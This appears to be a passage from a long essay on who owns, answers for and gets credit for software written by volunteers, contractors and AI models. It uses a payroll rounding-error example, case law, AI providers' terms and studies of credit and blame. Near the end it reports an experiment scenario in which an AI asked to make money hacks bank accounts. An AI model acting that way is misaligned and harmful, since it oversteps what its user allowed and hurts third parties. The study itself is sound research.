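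| The firm's own instructions asked for wages to be rounded down | Nothing | £4,000 |
| The contractor has closed down and has no insurance | Nothing | £4,000 |

The employees receive their £4,000 in every row. If they had to pursue the contractor themselves, they would bear the risk of the cap and of the closure, neither of which they could have known about.

The cap matters more the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. The employment lawyer Sara Kauder tells Dobson that employees seldom check electronic payslips, so mistakes can continue for several pay periods. After three months the shortfall would be £12,000, and with liability capped at £3,000, the payroll firm would bear the other £9,000.

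The firm must also explain and correct the error, and for this it may need the contractor's help more than compensation. If the contractor delivered a finished program without source code or notes, the firm can't tell the employer what happened until the contractor responds. A careful client therefore asks for the source code, the documentation and a period of support in the original contract, when it can still withhold payment.

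### Why the client answers

The client chose the contractor and could have chosen a better one or done the work itself, but its customers had no such choice. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption pointed out that parents generally know nothing about a school's contractors or their competence, and that only the school can check. The 400 employees are in the same position as those parents when it comes to the payroll firm's programmers.

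A client can also prepare for mistakes. It can test the work and price in errors, as it could with a free software library, but it can also require proof of the contractor's insurance and buy its own. An individual employee has no practical way to insure against errors in a rounding routine that someone else wrote.

The client's profit is a weaker reason, because almost everyone who hires anyone benefits from the result, even if it seems fair that a company should pay for the failures of work it makes money from. In an 1840 passage that the Court of Appeal quotes in *Burger*, a judge pointed out that if benefit were enough, someone who hired a coach would be liable for the coachman's driving, and a shopper for the carelessness of the shop's delivery man. Profit supports accountability only when combined with some control over the work or some promise about it.

 

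The best reason to ask the payroll firm is that it put its name on the program and invited employers to rely on it, and the employer knows no other name. The European court relied on the same point in its reasoning about the coffee machine and the airbag, and the point applies even when the company did not make the product. It also makes *Burger* an uncomfortable decision, because a customer at the door of a pub sees the pub's name above it and is unlikely to study the badge on a doorman's jacket.

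The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that only the person at fault should be liable, and that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them. Lady Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Risk Solutions fits that description. Recourse also meets much of Williams's objection, because a solvent contractor who caused the loss ends up paying for it. The client bears the cost only when recourse fails, and it had a better chance than its customers of foreseeing that failure.

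### When the client cannot judge the work

Clients often hire specialists because nobody on their own staff can do the job. A payroll firm without programmers cannot find a rounding error by reading code, so it may seem unfair to hold the firm accountable for an error it could not have recognised.

The courts have had little sympathy with this objection. In a 1938 case about safety in a coal mine, which the UK Supreme Court cites, Lord Macmillan said that an owner without technical training must run the mine through somebody who has it, and remains responsible however competent that person is. Lord Greene said much the same of hospital trustees in 1942, holding that their inability to treat patients themselves was no defence when the treatment went wrong.

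These judges were deciding who should compensate the victim, not who deserved blame. A payroll firm that chose an experienced contractor, tested the program thoroughly and still missed an obscure fault has done nothing wrong, but it still owes the money because it promised correct wages. A firm that tested nothing owes the same sum, and its customers also have good reason to be angry with it.

Testing work often takes much less expertise than making it. Anyone with a calculator can work out that an employee who works 167 hours at £15.86 an hour should get gross pay of £2,648.62. The faulty program gives £2,638.60. The payroll firm could have found the error by running a few dozen old payslips through the program, without reading the code. The IRS recommends that employers who outsource their payroll taxes do an equally simple check by logging in to the government's payment system from time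 to time to see whether the money has arrived. It warns that some people posing as payroll companies have stolen such payments.

Such checks have to continue after the contractor starts work. Deneys' *Independent contractor defence and wrongfulness* describes a South African case in which a road authority argued that it had done enough by appointing competent contractors. The court disagreed because a statute also required the authority to monitor the work, and the authority had dealt with problems at a known low point in the road only after they arose.

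Some work can't be judged from a sample of results. A bank's computer system may handle ordinary payments perfectly and still fail on the first busy morning. The client can pay an independent specialist to examine such work. Under DORA, a financial firm that uses a technically complex service must make sure that its auditors have the skills to assess it. In 2018, without adequate checks, the British bank TSB moved millions of customers to a new system run by a sister company, Sabis, and many of them could not get into their accounts. UK regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to obtain enough assurance that Sabis was ready. The officer was responsible for questioning the supplier's claim that the system would work, but not for understanding every part of it.

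Courts do not always hold the client accountable. In *The Washington Supreme Court Affirms Landowners May Delegate Their Duty to Invitees*, Yates, Beyerlein and Kumar (2023) report that the court let a landowner delegate to a qualified contractor its duty to deal with known or obvious dangers. The 2023 decision meant that the landowner was not responsible for the injury to the contractor's employee. That result is easier to defend than it would be for a passer-by, because the worker's own employer was the expert on the danger and had agreed to manage it. The 400 employees have no such connection with the payroll contractor.

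An audit right can also be useless in practice. A small firm that rents computing from one of the largest technology companies will not get to inspect the data centres and has little power to change the standard contract. It can still decide how much to promise its own customers. A payroll firm that cannot verify a component could leave it out, check its results by hand, or tell employers which calculations it does not guarantee.

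### What a good client deserves credit for

A client can be accountable for a whole program without deserving credit for all of it. If the client only paid for the program and put its label on it, it has shown good judgement at most, and may just have been lucky. Bradford holds that an achievement requires competently carrying out a difficult process, and paying an invoice is not difficult for a company that has the money.

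Commissioning can be difficult, though. The client may have to work out what its customers need, recognise talent that others have overlooked, and reject a plausible draft at some expense. Film-makers acknowledge this work by giving the Academy Award for best picture to the producers, with other awards for the director, writers and actors. In the *Reid* case, the charity had devised the scene of a homeless family in the style of a Nativity, which the sculptor then made. The US Supreme Court left open whether this made the charity a joint author.

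A useful test of a client's credit is which merits the work would lack if the client had been lazy. Suppose the payroll firm noticed that people who change jobs halfway through a month are often paid wrongly, and sent the program back twice until it handled them properly. The firm deserves credit for the program's reliability in those cases, and the contractor for the neat method that made it possible. A supermarket that develops its own biscuit recipe shares credit for the taste, whereas one that picks a finished biscuit from the bakery's catalogue deserves credit only for picking well. Agassi can take credit for the life in *Open* and for describing it so candidly, and Moehringer for the prose.

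Leaving out the maker's name deceives people if they take the visible name to be the maker's. Few shoppers think a supermarket's name on a packet of biscuits means that its executives baked them. But a student who hands in a bought essay is claiming the skill that the examiner wants to measure, and the writer's consent doesn't make that claim true. England made it a crime in 2022 to sell such essays to students.

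Contractors can also lose future work if they have to stay anonymous. A programmer who isn't allowed to mention the payroll routine can't show it to the next client. The payroll firm could pay extra for this confidentiality, or let the programmer describe the job privately to prospective clients while still selling the software under its own name.

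## AI providers' terms compared with licences and outsourcing contracts

When a payroll firm gets its rounding routine from an AI model rather than a volunteer or a contractor, it describes what it wants, receives code within seconds, and pays the model's provider a subscription or a small fee for each request. The provider's standard terms, which few customers can negotiate, settle who owns the code and who pays if it is wrong.

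### What the providers promise

Three of the best-known providers, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), leave any ownership of the output to the customer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, assign to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do much the same for businesses. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, for developers who build on its models, state only that Google won't claim ownership. The words "if any" are there because a provider can transfer only rights that exist, and copyright may not protect AI output. OpenAI and Google also warn that other users may receive similar output.

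OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not guarantee that the output is right. OpenAI and Anthropic supply their services "as is", the phrase in the MIT licence, and refuse to promise accuracy. ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer on Inaccurate or Offensive Output*, a record of Google's terms from July 2026, quotes the company's advice to "use discretion" before relying on generated content. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, which it replaced in January 2026, promised that the service would work as its documentation described but made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of the output.

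The providers also cap what they would pay if a claim succeeded. Anthropic limits businesses to the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's limit for individuals is 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use six months' payments, with the same $100 minimum. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give consumers more protection by promising "reasonable skill and care", the standard that English law implies into a contractor's work. That promise covers how OpenAI runs the service, not whether a particular answer is correct, and the cap still applies to people who use the service for business.

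AI providers' terms make users responsible for checking output. OpenAI requires individual users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. It also forbids them to use output about a person for decisions that could seriously affect that person, including employment decisions. A clerk who asked a personal ChatGPT account whether to dock someone's wages, and acted on the answer, would probably break this rule. A programmer who asked for a rounding routine would not break it, because the code isn't about a person. Anthropic's business customers must also warn their own users to check factual statements independently, so the warning is passed on to later users much as the MIT disclaimer is.

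The terms have less to do with credit. OpenAI doesn't ask individual users to name ChatGPT as a source, but it forbids them to present its output as human-made. A programmer may therefore leave ChatGPT unmentioned, but may not tell a client that a person wrote all the code.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply the same approach to agents, which are AI systems that act for a user. Users are responsible for supervising OpenAI's agents, called Dots, and for whatever the agents do and buy on their behalf. By contrast, an employer whose human buyer ignored clear instructions could discipline the buyer and might recover some of the money.

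### The indemnity that business customers get

Business customers do get one substantial protection, against other people's intellectual property claims. If a software company sued the payroll firm because the rounding routine copied its code, Anthropic would defend a paying customer and pay any judgment, and its usual cap would not apply. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against similar claims. Google's business computing division, Google Cloud, offers two indemnities, one for claims about the data Google trained its models on and one for claims about the output. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces a version of Google's clause that excludes free use and anyone who keeps using the output after the rights holder has complained.

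The exclusions could matter to a payroll firm that builds software. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with non-OpenAI products, and such a firm would normally do both. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from such changes, so the firm would have a good argument that it was still covered if the copied lines were already in the code Claude produced.

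OpenAI's terms for individuals also require a business that uses an individual account to cover OpenAI's losses from outsiders' claims about the business's use of the service. If the 400 underpaid employees sued OpenAI, the payroll firm would have to pay OpenAI's lawyers. The Apache licence has a similar rule, but only for a redistributor that chose to sell a warranty. Under Anthropic's milder commercial terms, the customer indemnifies Anthropic only for claims about the customer's inputs or about uses that Anthropic forbids.

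### How far the two analogies hold

| | Free library under the MIT licence | Contractor | AI provider on business terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | The copyright holder, in the licence file | Usually only the client | Usually only the customer |
| Who guarantees correctness | Nobody | The contractor, as far as the contract or the law requires | Nobody, unless the customer guarantees it to its own buyers |
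| Who can inspect | Anyone can read the code | The client can question the programmer, and read the code if the contract allows | The customer can read the output, but not the model or its training data |
| Recourse for a wrong result | Usually none | A claim under a warranty or indemnity, or for carelessness, up to any cap | Usually none |
| Recourse for an outsider's copyright claim | None | An indemnity, if the client negotiated one | An indemnity for paid use, with exclusions |

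An AI provider resembles a contractor in that the customer writes a specification, rejects drafts, and sells the result under its own name. But a contractor must take reasonable care and risks losing the client over bad work, whereas losing one customer over a faulty routine makes no difference to an AI provider. A contractor's programmer also usually knows whether a routine came from someone else's library, which the provider often can't tell.

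The AI provider's warranty terms are the same as those of a free software library. Part of the defence of those terms still applies, since the payroll firm knows what the routine is for and can test it, as it can with a library. But the provider can't defend the terms by saying the work is a gift, because the firm is paying.

Thousands of people have used a popular library and reported its faults, which can partly replace a warranty. A routine that a model writes for one firm has had no other users. So although both come "as is", the firm has more reason to test the generated code, and it has to budget for that testing when it compares the cost of a model with the cost of a programmer.

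### The payroll error in AI-written code

Suppose a programmer at the payroll firm asks a model for a routine to round wages. The code rounds hourly pay down to the nearest ten pence. The programmer tests it on two employees, who earn £14.50 and £16.00 an hour, sees the correct pay for both, and adds it to the program. An employee on £15.86 an hour then loses about £10 a month, as do 399 others.

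The employees claim the £4,000 from their employer, which recovers it from the payroll firm if the sales contract promised correct wages. The payroll firm probably can't recover it from the AI provider. The provider's indemnity covers copied code, not calculation errors, and a claim for breach of contract would probably fail because the provider never promised accuracy. Even if the claim succeeded, a firm that had spent £900 on Claude in the past year could recover no more than £900. A British firm would have to take the claim to an arbitrator in Dublin under Anthropic's commercial terms, or to the courts of San Francisco under OpenAI's European terms, which few firms would do for £4,000.

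With a human contractor, who bore the loss depended partly on who had made the mistake. Under the AI provider's terms, the payroll firm bears it whether the programmer asked for wages to be rounded down or the model misread a clear request.

The firm must also explain the error to the employer, and nobody at the provider can help. The programmer can ask the model what the code does and may get a good answer. But unless the original conversation is still open, the model has no record of having written the routine, so any reason it gave for choosing ten pence would be a guess. Someone at the firm has to understand the code well enough to answer for it, which takes more than having typed the request.

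The firm can easily repair its own copy, but warning other firms is much harder than with a library, whose maintainer can post a notice to all its users. The model may have written similar routines for a dozen other payroll firms, each worded a little differently, and there is no public list of who has them. The provider can train its next model to avoid the mistake, but that won't fix code already in use.

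### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a company's duty to its own customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page setting out this policy.

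Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

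The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a generative model. But the tribunal applied the ordinary law of careless misstatement, which requires a company to take care over the information it offers customers, whatever produced it.

Later rulings dealt with the providers' own liability and how far warnings protect them. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The only person who saw the accusation was a journalist, who had read OpenAI's warnings about errors and soon established that it was untrue. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ruled against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had posted publicly that the campaign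 group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim.

A warning protects a provider best when the person reading the output has also seen the warning and can check the output. The 400 employees never saw the provider's terms or the code, so a warning that OpenAI or Anthropic gave the payroll firm is no reason to pay them less.

### Ownership without liability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a version of this problem in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), which named four barriers to accountability in computing. Many people contribute to a program, so no one feels answerable for the whole. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer, as Air Canada came close to doing in 2024. And software companies claim strong property rights in their programs while disclaiming liability for the harm they cause. Nissenbaum objected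 that ownership normally brings burdens as well as profits. She proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for consumer software and for software with serious effects on people.

The AI provider keeps the model, which is the valuable property and the source of its income, and the faults in the payroll firm's rounding routine came from the model. Providers could answer that ownership and liability still go together because the firm owns the routine, as far as anyone can, but that answer overlooks their ownership of the model.

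A better argument for limiting providers' liability is that they cannot tell which requests could lead to large losses, so they would have to charge every customer more to cover them. A request for a rounding routine looks the same whether someone is splitting a restaurant bill or a payroll firm is paying 400 people. Anthropic says in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service on those terms without the limits on its liability. Suppose a request costs five pence and one in every 100,000 leads to a £4,000 loss. Guaranteeing the output would add four pence to each request, nearly doubling the price, and customers who wanted a birthday poem would be paying for the payroll firm's risk. The firm can limit that risk far more cheaply by testing the code.

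This is a good argument against guaranteeing everything, but a weaker one against offering any guarantee of accuracy, because a provider could sell such a guarantee separately to customers who describe their use, as companies do for open-source software. The copyright indemnity shows that providers can pool a large, uncertain risk when customers demand it. There is a principled reason to start with copyright, since the provider chose the training data and the customer cannot inspect it. The same reasoning would support holding providers liable for faults they found in their own tests and did not disclose.

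A provider is also less convincing when it claims not to know how its product will be used if it designed that product for a particular profession. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare knowing that doctors will use it in treating patients. Yet under its terms, clinicians must verify the information every time and must not rely "primarily or solely" on it for decisions about a patient. Its product for financial services is for "informational purposes only". The final decision about a patient should stay with the clinician, who can examine the patient, as OpenAI can't. But if OpenAI advertises a level of accuracy to hospitals, it should have to answer for that claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will also limit the effect of such disclaimers when defective software injures someone.

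### Who can be the author

American courts have held that an AI system cannot be an author under copyright law. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, reasoning that the Copyright Act is written for authors who can own property, die, leave heirs and sign documents. Thaler also argued that the machine had worked for him like an employee, which would make him the author of a work made for hire. The court held that this rule also requires a human to have created the work. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

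Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed to the image, so the courts did not decide how much a person must contribute. The Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report, which concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. In one example, a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe left the cat's breed and pose to the system, which also added an unrequested human hand. Users can still claim copyright in their own material that remains visible in the output, in changes they make to it, and in a creative selection or arrangement of it.

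Other countries can have different rules. The UK's 1988 copyright act, for example, gave authorship of a computer-generated work to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for it.

In the United States, a payroll firm may have no copyright in a routine that a model wrote from a short prompt. The provider's assignment of rights wouldn't help, because there would be no copyright to assign. A competitor that obtained the code could copy it, although the firm might be able to protect it as a trade secret. The firm would also find it hard to insist on credit if it shared the routine under the MIT licence, as a volunteer might. The licence's requirement to keep the author's name rests on copyright, so someone who removed the firm's name from a wholly AI-written file might break no rule.

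The firm can still be liable for that routine. Copyright depends on whether a person created the expression, whereas the firm's liability comes from selling the program and promising that it worked. A blogger who posts a chatbot's false accusation against a neighbour can be sued for defamation even if the blogger owns no copyright in the text. Someone who publishes AI output that reproduces a protected song can infringe the songwriter's copyright without knowing that the song exists.

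The provider may be liable too. In November 2025 a court in Munich held OpenAI responsible for German song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The ruling suggests that a term making the user responsible for output applies between the user and the provider, but does not determine what either owes the songwriter.

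### Credit for the people whose work trained the model

Models learn from other people's work, and those people rarely get credit when it influences an output. OpenAI acknowledges one form of this problem in its service terms, where it warns that generated code may be subject to open-source licences. If a model reproduced a substantial part of a volunteer's MIT-licensed routine, a payroll firm that used the code in its software would have to include the volunteer's copyright notice, but might not know whose name to put in it.

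The problem is harder with ideas, because copyright does not protect them. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers ask ChatGPT to draft a paragraph. The paragraph's argument closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by a scholar called Smith, which the researchers have never read. They publish it and disclose that they used ChatGPT, but they do not cite Smith.

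Plagiarism normally gives one person unearned credit and denies credit to the person who earned it. As Earp and colleagues point out, disclosure can prevent the first wrong but not the second, since readers who learn that a model drafted a paragraph still don't learn that the argument in it is Smith's. They also miss the later debate. If another scholar found an error in Smith's argument in 1978, a reader who doesn't know the argument is hers may repeat the error.

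How the idea reached the researchers affects who is at fault. If they gave the model Smith's article and failed to cite it, they were negligent. If the model found the article in a search, it could have supplied a link, and the missing citation is a fault in the tool or in the researchers' checking. Fault is harder to assign if the idea came from patterns the model learned in training. The model might then have produced the same argument even if Smith had never written, in which case it is doubtful that anyone wronged her. A well-known paper is more likely to have influenced what the model produced.

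Earp and colleagues call this last case a responsibility gap, a harm with no obvious agent to blame. A language model can't share the blame as a colleague could if they had passed on Smith's idea as their own. Earp and colleagues allow that researchers who knowingly take the risk may be partly responsible. The provider also deserves some of the responsibility, because it chose the training data and decided how much effort to put into identifying sources. If identifying them was impossible, though, it is fair to ask the provider only to admit that and keep working on the problem.

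How fully an AI system's sources can be credited depends on how it produces its answers. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a March briefing from the non-profit behind a widely used family of content licences, explains why training sources are hard to credit. A model doesn't retrieve its training data when it answers, the same information may appear in thousands of places, and a developer who collected a web page may not know who wrote each part of it. The briefing recommends crediting the model and its training datasets as far as they are known, and linking to any page the system retrieves while answering. It leaves the rest to policy and to social norms like academic citation, and warns that impractical requirements could discourage legitimate reuse.

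A July follow-up, *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), is more optimistic and rejects the idea that missing credit is an inevitable result of the technology. Many systems now search for sources before they answer. Claude, for example, divides the pages it retrieves into numbered passages and can link a statement to the passage that supports it. The article also cites a study in which more than 30% of answers from leading models with web search gave no source at all. Models that can search don't always do so, and an answer written without a search has no retrieved page to link to. A link also shows where readers can check a claim, which is not always where the model learned it. A link to a 2020 textbook would help someone verify Smith's argument but would not credit Smith.

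Most output has no single creator, so credit could follow what each contribution changed, how original it was, and how much control the contributor had over the result. Suppose the payroll programmer told the model how to treat people who change jobs in the middle of a month, and rejected three versions that got it wrong. Without the programmer, the routine would lack that feature. The provider's engineers made the model capable of writing code in general, but had no say in this routine. The routine would probably be the same if any one of the many programmers whose code trained the model had never written code, but it would not exist if none of them had.

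Their claim is therefore mainly collective, and readers of the payroll program's documentation would learn very little from seeing each of them named. A published description of the training data, or money for the open-source projects the model learned from, would meet that claim better. A person is due individual credit when a distinctive piece of their work reappears, as in Smith's case or that of a volunteer whose routine the model copied nearly line for line. Someone who publishes AI output can look for such cases with a code-matching tool or a literature search, and can add a missing name when a reader points it out.

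## Whether AI users earn less credit than blame

If a rounding routine written by a model underpays 400 people, the payroll firm's managers will ask why the programmer tested it on only two employees. If the routine had worked, they probably would not have praised the programmer for asking a model to write it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that such unequal treatment can be fair. Klenk calls the argument influential and says it implies that the more people rely on AI, the more blame they risk and the less praise they can expect.

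### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone who causes harm through recklessness or negligence can deserve blame for it, even if they did not intend it.
2. Someone deserves credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice.
3. Generative AI lets people produce good results with less effort, talent and sacrifice.
4. Generative AI does not make carelessness any more excusable.

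AI users therefore tend to earn less credit than they would for the same work done unaided, but they remain just as open to blame. John Danaher, who co-wrote the paper, quotes its published summary in a blog post of the same name: AI "elevates the bar for earning credit", while the standards for blame stay the same. The reasoning about credit draws on the debate over human enhancement, which concerns how far technological help reduces an athlete's credit for a performance.

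Few people would dispute that carelessness is enough for blame. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame, despite meaning no harm and needing no talent to cause it. But this premise doesn't cover an obscure fault that thorough testing missed.

The condition on credit is easier to meet than it looks, because it requires only one of effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who writes one precise instruction in a minute could meet it through talent alone. Choosing what to ask for, prompting and checking can all take skill. For example, specifying how to pay people who change jobs mid-month takes knowledge of payroll, whereas anyone can type "write a rounding routine".

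Checking may be the work that most deserves credit, but it may also be the least noticed. Suppose the programmer compares the routine's results with last year's payslips, sees that 400 people would each lose £10, and corrects the code before release. The program pays people properly because of the programmer, but nobody hears about the correction because nobody lost money.

Three of the paper's authors have since argued that using a model, even to write complete drafts, can under certain conditions resemble the work of a senior author (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *Authorship without writing*, 2025).

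AI usually reduces the effort behind a given piece of text or code, but not necessarily the effort someone puts into a day's work, since a programmer can spend the time saved on testing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry about "achievement gaps", in which workers can't claim credit for useful results because they only supervise the machines that produce them. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that automation can also create new opportunities for achievement at work. On this view, the danger is that workers become subservient to AI and so lose autonomy rather than achievement.

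The claim that standards for blame stay the same is the least secure of the four. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves wrote that people who vet text must pay extra attention when a model produced it, which implies a higher standard of care. But models have become much more reliable since 2023, and skipping a check is less careless when a tool rarely fails, as with a calculator. How much checking a user owes depends on how often the tool errs at that kind of task and how much harm an error would do, so a routine that sets 400 people's wages needs more checking than a birthday poem.

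Testing an AI tool's output protects a programmer from blame, and because it is skilled work, it also earns credit. The gap between blame and credit is therefore widest for someone who skims the output and releases it, and much narrower for someone who tests it well.

### Whether AI is a special case

Much of the gap between credit and blame would exist without AI, because it arises in any task that is easy to do well but can be done carelessly. People don't praise a commuter for driving to work safely, but they would blame one who caused a crash. Similarly, a payroll firm that copies a volunteer's free routine earns no credit for writing it but can still deserve blame for not testing it.

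People who delegate work to other people also earn less credit than blame. But a contractor earns the programming credit that the client gives up and can take a share of the blame, whereas a model can do neither.

Experiments disagree about whether people treat help from AI as they treat other help. Formosa and colleagues (2025) found that the more help a writer had, the less people saw the writer as an author and as responsible for the text. *What Makes Creation Human* (Cao 2026) says this effect did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI. The drop in responsibility fits poorly with the asymmetry thesis, which predicts that only credit should fall.

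Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than employees who had other help or none. They ran four preregistered experiments (they recorded their predictions before collecting the data) with 4,439 participants. People who imagined using AI at work expected others to think less of them. In a hiring task, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users. These ratings concern a worker's character and ability, not who made a particular piece of work, so it could be true both that people reduce credit for any help and that they hold AI use against the person.

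### The experiment in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the asymmetry in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024). Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post after quickly skimming it. In one version, Robin wrote the post without AI, using information from the internet. In another, Robin gave short prompts to an ordinary language model. In a third, Robin used a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post either provided useful information that benefited many people or spread harmful disinformation.

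Each participant read one of the six stories and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The researchers had predicted that Robin would receive more credit when using the personalised model than the ordinary one, and about the same blame with either. They collected the data between July and September 2023 and kept 1,802 participants: 448 in the UK, 463 in the US, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore.

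The table gives the differences in points. The number in brackets is Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: ordinary model compared with no AI | −18.5 (0.74)* | −24.7 (0.96)* | −11.8 (0.59)* | No usable data |
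| Credit: personalised model compared with ordinary model | +14.3 (0.58)* | +17.6 (0.68)* | +5.1 (0.26) | +17.6 (0.68)* |
| Blame: ordinary model compared with no AI | +11.4 (0.67)* | +5.5 (0.33) | −3.1 (0.20) | No usable data |
| Blame: personalised model compared with ordinary model | +1.8 (0.11) | −2.7 (0.16) | +5.3 (0.34)* | +3.7 (0.18) |

In all three countries with a usable comparison, participants gave Robin less credit for using an ordinary model than for writing unaided. With a personalised model, Robin's credit was only four to seven points lower than for unaided writing, and none of these differences was statistically significant. One participant in Singapore explained that the output was based on Robin's own work. The unusual result in China, more blame for the personalised model, disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' experience of language models and attitudes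 to technology. In the UK, participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model than for using none, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that people may suspect a personalised model repeats faults in its user's past work, but that would not explain the extra blame for using the ordinary model.

Participants gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit in every condition, including when Robin used no AI. Earp and colleagues caution that credit and blame were rated on separate scales, so a 70 on one may not match a 70 on the other. Still, the result suggests that using AI widened an existing gap. In the US and China, the gap widened mainly because credit fell. In the UK, credit fell and blame also rose.

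Robin skims the post in every story. Keeping carelessness constant makes the comparison of blame clean, but it means the experiment tested the kind of user for whom the gap between credit and blame should be widest. It did not test how much credit people would give Robin for spending two hours checking the post. The Singapore comparison with unaided writing is missing because a programming error showed those participants information about language models before they gave their ratings.

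### Who gets the rest of the credit and blame

*Who Shaped What* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Houde and Weisz (2025), who varied the type and amount of an AI's contribution to a piece of writing, and whether the AI offered it unprompted. All three factors affected how much credit the 155 participants gave. Participants also gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution, so some of the credit that users lose seems to go to nobody.

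People may overestimate their own share of the work. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) asked participants to rate who had done more of the creative thinking behind an idea, from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. Those who let the model lead and produce the idea in a single step gave an average rating of 40, as did those who led the process themselves and took suggestions.

The way an AI is described also affects credit and blame. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art*, told some participants about a tool that an artist used and others about an AI artist with human-like qualities. The second group held the AI more responsible. Emphasizing a system's independence may therefore reduce the credit an artist gets or the blame a company gets. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, a set of experiments from 2023, found that people praised AI assistants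 more than they blamed them, the reverse of the pattern for Robin.

An AI system can receive more blame than its user. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a case in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The user had set a harmless goal and the AI had chosen the criminal means, so the case is very different from skimming a blog post. Still, 45 is a lot of blame for someone who asked for nothing wrong.

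A legal system that cannot assign fault to software has to assign it elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) found that many mock jurors blamed an AI system when they could. When the researchers removed that option, the blame often shifted to the AI's user, the victim, or both. Blaming the victim is particularly worrying because in many places a victim who shares the fault receives less compensation.

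### The price of admitting AI use

People can protect their credit by keeping quiet about their use of AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work (summarised in Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). But hiding AI use is risky, because trust falls further when someone else reveals it, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

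Programmers face a similar penalty, at least in some workplaces. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only whether its author had supposedly used AI. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI (d = −0.46); among those who had, it was close to zero (−0.02). Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with random labels for whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.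 The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the author's competence (d = −0.07), although the study was large enough to detect a penalty similar in size to the earlier one.

The Microsoft researchers did not preregister their study, and they placed the disclosure in the short message that accompanies a code change, where some reviewers may have missed it. Others did see it, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the AI label and 7 of 236 without. The two studies suggest that much of the penalty reflects unfamiliarity and may fade. *Inspired or entitled* similarly argues that once everyone in an office uses AI, knowing that a colleague uses it reveals little about that colleague.

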